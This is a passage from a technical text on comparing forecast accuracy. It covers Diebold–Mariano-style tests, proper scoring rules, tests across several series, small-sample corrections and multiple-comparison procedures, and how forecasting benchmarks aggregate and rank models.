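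Diebold also insists that the test compares forecasts, not models. To choose between two models, one should use the whole sample, for example through the marginal likelihood, the probability density that a model gives to all the data. For a Bayesian dynamic linear model, the two approaches are nearly the same, because the marginal likelihood is the product of the one-step forecast densities, so its logarithm is minus the total logarithmic score over the whole record.

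### Testing stated uncertainty

The same four steps give meaningless results with squared standardized errors. If two models make identical point forecasts but one has ten times the forecast variance, its squared standardized errors are a tenth of the other's in every period. The test would then show the wider forecasts to be significantly better, whatever the true variance.

Using each period's distance from one, $|u_t^2-1|$, does not solve this. For normal errors, its average is lowest when the stated variance is about 2.4 times the true variance. The average of the logarithmic distance, $|\log u_t^2|$, is lowest when the stated variance is about 0.45 times the true variance. The target of one applies to the average of the squares, and a correct model's individual squares are usually far from it.

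A proper score avoids this problem because its expected value is lowest for the true distribution. The analyst replaces the percentage errors in the first step with each model's score for that period and leaves the rest unchanged. *Forecaster's Dilemma* describes the test in this general form. The score still needs a finite variance, so when errors are very heavy-tailed, the analyst needs the Student t logarithmic score instead of the Dawid–Sebastiani score.

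### One test for several series

Running the test separately on each metal gives four p-values, which may lead to different conclusions. Forecasters of electricity prices get 24 p-values, one for each hour of the day. *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* (2018) introduced a version that reduces each model's 24 errors for a day to one number, such as the sum of their absolute values, and then tests the daily difference between the two models' numbers. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) notes that having a single p-value makes it easier to display comparisons of many models.

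For the metals, adding up each model's four absolute percentage errors each day and comparing the sums would test the difference in the simple average of the MAPEs. If the errors were in dollars, copper would dominate the sums. The daily sums allow for correlation between the metals because a day on which all four forecasts have large errors counts as one observation.

A sum can hide opposite results. If one model is better on copper by three standard errors and worse on zinc by the same amount, the two can cancel. *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* (2021) instead tests whether a whole vector of average differences is zero. With $p$ series and $\hat\Omega$ for the estimated long-run covariance matrix of the daily differences, the statistic is

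$$N\,\bar d{\,}'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\,\bar d,$$

which is approximately chi-square with $p$ degrees of freedom if the forecasts are equally accurate. If the copper and zinc differences are uncorrelated, the statistic is $9+9=18$, with a p-value of about 0.0001. The test shows that the models differ but cannot name a winner, since each is better on one metal.

Another option is to test the difference in a joint proper score, as *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* does, which also accounts for the correlations the models predict between series.

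Treating every series and period as a separate observation is riskier. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods of forecasting monthly spending by 1,887 customers of a marketplace for technical services. Pooling gave them 66,068 errors per method, and almost every difference from the company's own method was significant. But the customers share calendar months, so a single shock can affect thousands of these errors at once. Islam and Mohammed therefore averaged the differences across customers within each month and tested the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods that had beaten the company's method were still significantly better, though they might not have been if the gaps had been smaller.

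### Few forecasts and many models

The normal distribution is only an approximation, and in short records the test rejects too often. The usual remedy, from Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, multiplies the statistic for $h$-step forecasts by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N+1-2h+h(h-1)/N}{N}}$$

and compares it with a Student t distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses it for forecasts of Canadian inflation and unemployment up to twelve months ahead. One step ahead, the factor is 0.998 for 210 forecasts and 0.95 for 10. With 24 forecasts made twelve steps ahead it is 0.52, which would halve the statistic.

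Comparing many models also produces false positives. Triantafyllopoulos's twenty autoregressions form 190 pairs. Even if all twenty were equally accurate, about nine or ten pairs would still differ significantly in tests at the 5% level. Testing only the model that looked best raises the chance of a false positive above 5%, because choosing the best result favours models that were lucky.

The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes White's reality check and Hansen's later refinement. Both test whether the best of many models really beats a chosen benchmark, accounting for the search across models. For comparisons with no natural benchmark, *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses the model confidence set, which repeatedly removes the worst model until the data show no clear difference among those that remain. It may leave several models, which reflects the evidence better than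 a single winner when the record is short.

### How recent benchmarks combine their series

Most large benchmarks that compare forecasting models on many data sets now combine ranks with geometric means. *Error Measures for Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) had already recommended a geometric mean for errors relative to a random walk, after studying 191 economic series.

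Shchur and colleagues' benchmark has 100 forecasting tasks and reports a win rate and a skill score for each model. The win rate is the chance that the model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the ratios of the model's errors to those of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The ratios are clipped to between 0.01 and 100 to keep one extreme task from determining the result.

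The two summaries can rank models differently. On probabilistic forecasts, TabPFN-TS came fourth by skill score but sixth by win rate. To check how reliable the rankings were, Shchur and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of tasks and recomputed the results. The leader, Chronos-2, stayed clearly ahead, but the order of the next two models was uncertain.

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) also takes the geometric mean of scaled errors relative to a seasonal naive forecast, and reports average rank as well. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) reports average rank, win rate and a chess-style Elo rating. Shchur and colleagues show that average rank, win rate and scores from the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies Elo ratings, give the same order when every model runs on every task.

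*EnergyBench* (2026), which covers European power markets, averages each model's errors before dividing by the benchmark's average error. If it averaged daily ratios instead, one calm day on which the benchmark was almost exactly right could dominate the result. It then gives every series equal weight, so its tables measure performance across forecasting problems rather than on the series that involve the most energy.

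Islam and Mohammed show how much a method's rank can depend on the level of detail. The company's own method, last year's value adjusted for recent momentum, came second of 19 when they scored forecasts of total spending, but 23rd of 25 on individual customers. The two comparisons differed in methods and dates, but that explains little of the gap. With the same 19 methods and dates for both, it came second on the total and 17th on individual customers. Weighting customers by their spending only moved it from 23rd to 20th. The total is much smoother than its parts, so even a simple method can forecast it well.

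### How far rankings move when the metric changes

Switching between measures of point error usually changes the middle of a ranking more than the top. In *QuitoBench* (2026), the rankings by absolute and squared error had a correlation of 0.73. Some models moved by up to three places, but the same model came first in both rankings. Shchur and colleagues' leading model also stayed first when they replaced a score for quantile forecasts with a scaled absolute error. Two models lower down, TFT and CatBoost, changed places.

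The choice of error measure can change which model ranks best. *Beyond MSE* (2026) studies series with irregular gaps between observations and replaces the squared error at the observed points with one that covers continuous time. At least one pair of models changed order on five of the eight data sets, and the best model changed on two.

Rankings can shift much more when one measure evaluates point forecasts and the other evaluates uncertainty. In one group of data sets in *LiveHouse-TS*, the model with the highest win rate on root mean squared error (77%) had the lowest win rate on the CRPS (17%). In another group, each model's win rates on the two measures were almost the same.

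Islam and Mohammed's results are the closest parallel to the conflict between the MAPE and the MSSE. They used the same procedure to build each method's prediction intervals from its own past errors, then scored the intervals on their width and on the values that fell outside them. The correlation between the rankings on point accuracy and on intervals was only 0.39, and the method with the most accurate point forecasts ranked eleventh on intervals. For customers who bought only occasionally, the correlation was 0.02.

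On the public M5 data set of Walmart sales, however, the same correlation was 0.89. Islam and Mohammed first suspected that the difference arose because their own comparison mixed many kinds of method. When they added five pretrained models to the seven simple methods in the M5 comparison, the correlation stayed at 0.89, so the cause is still unknown.
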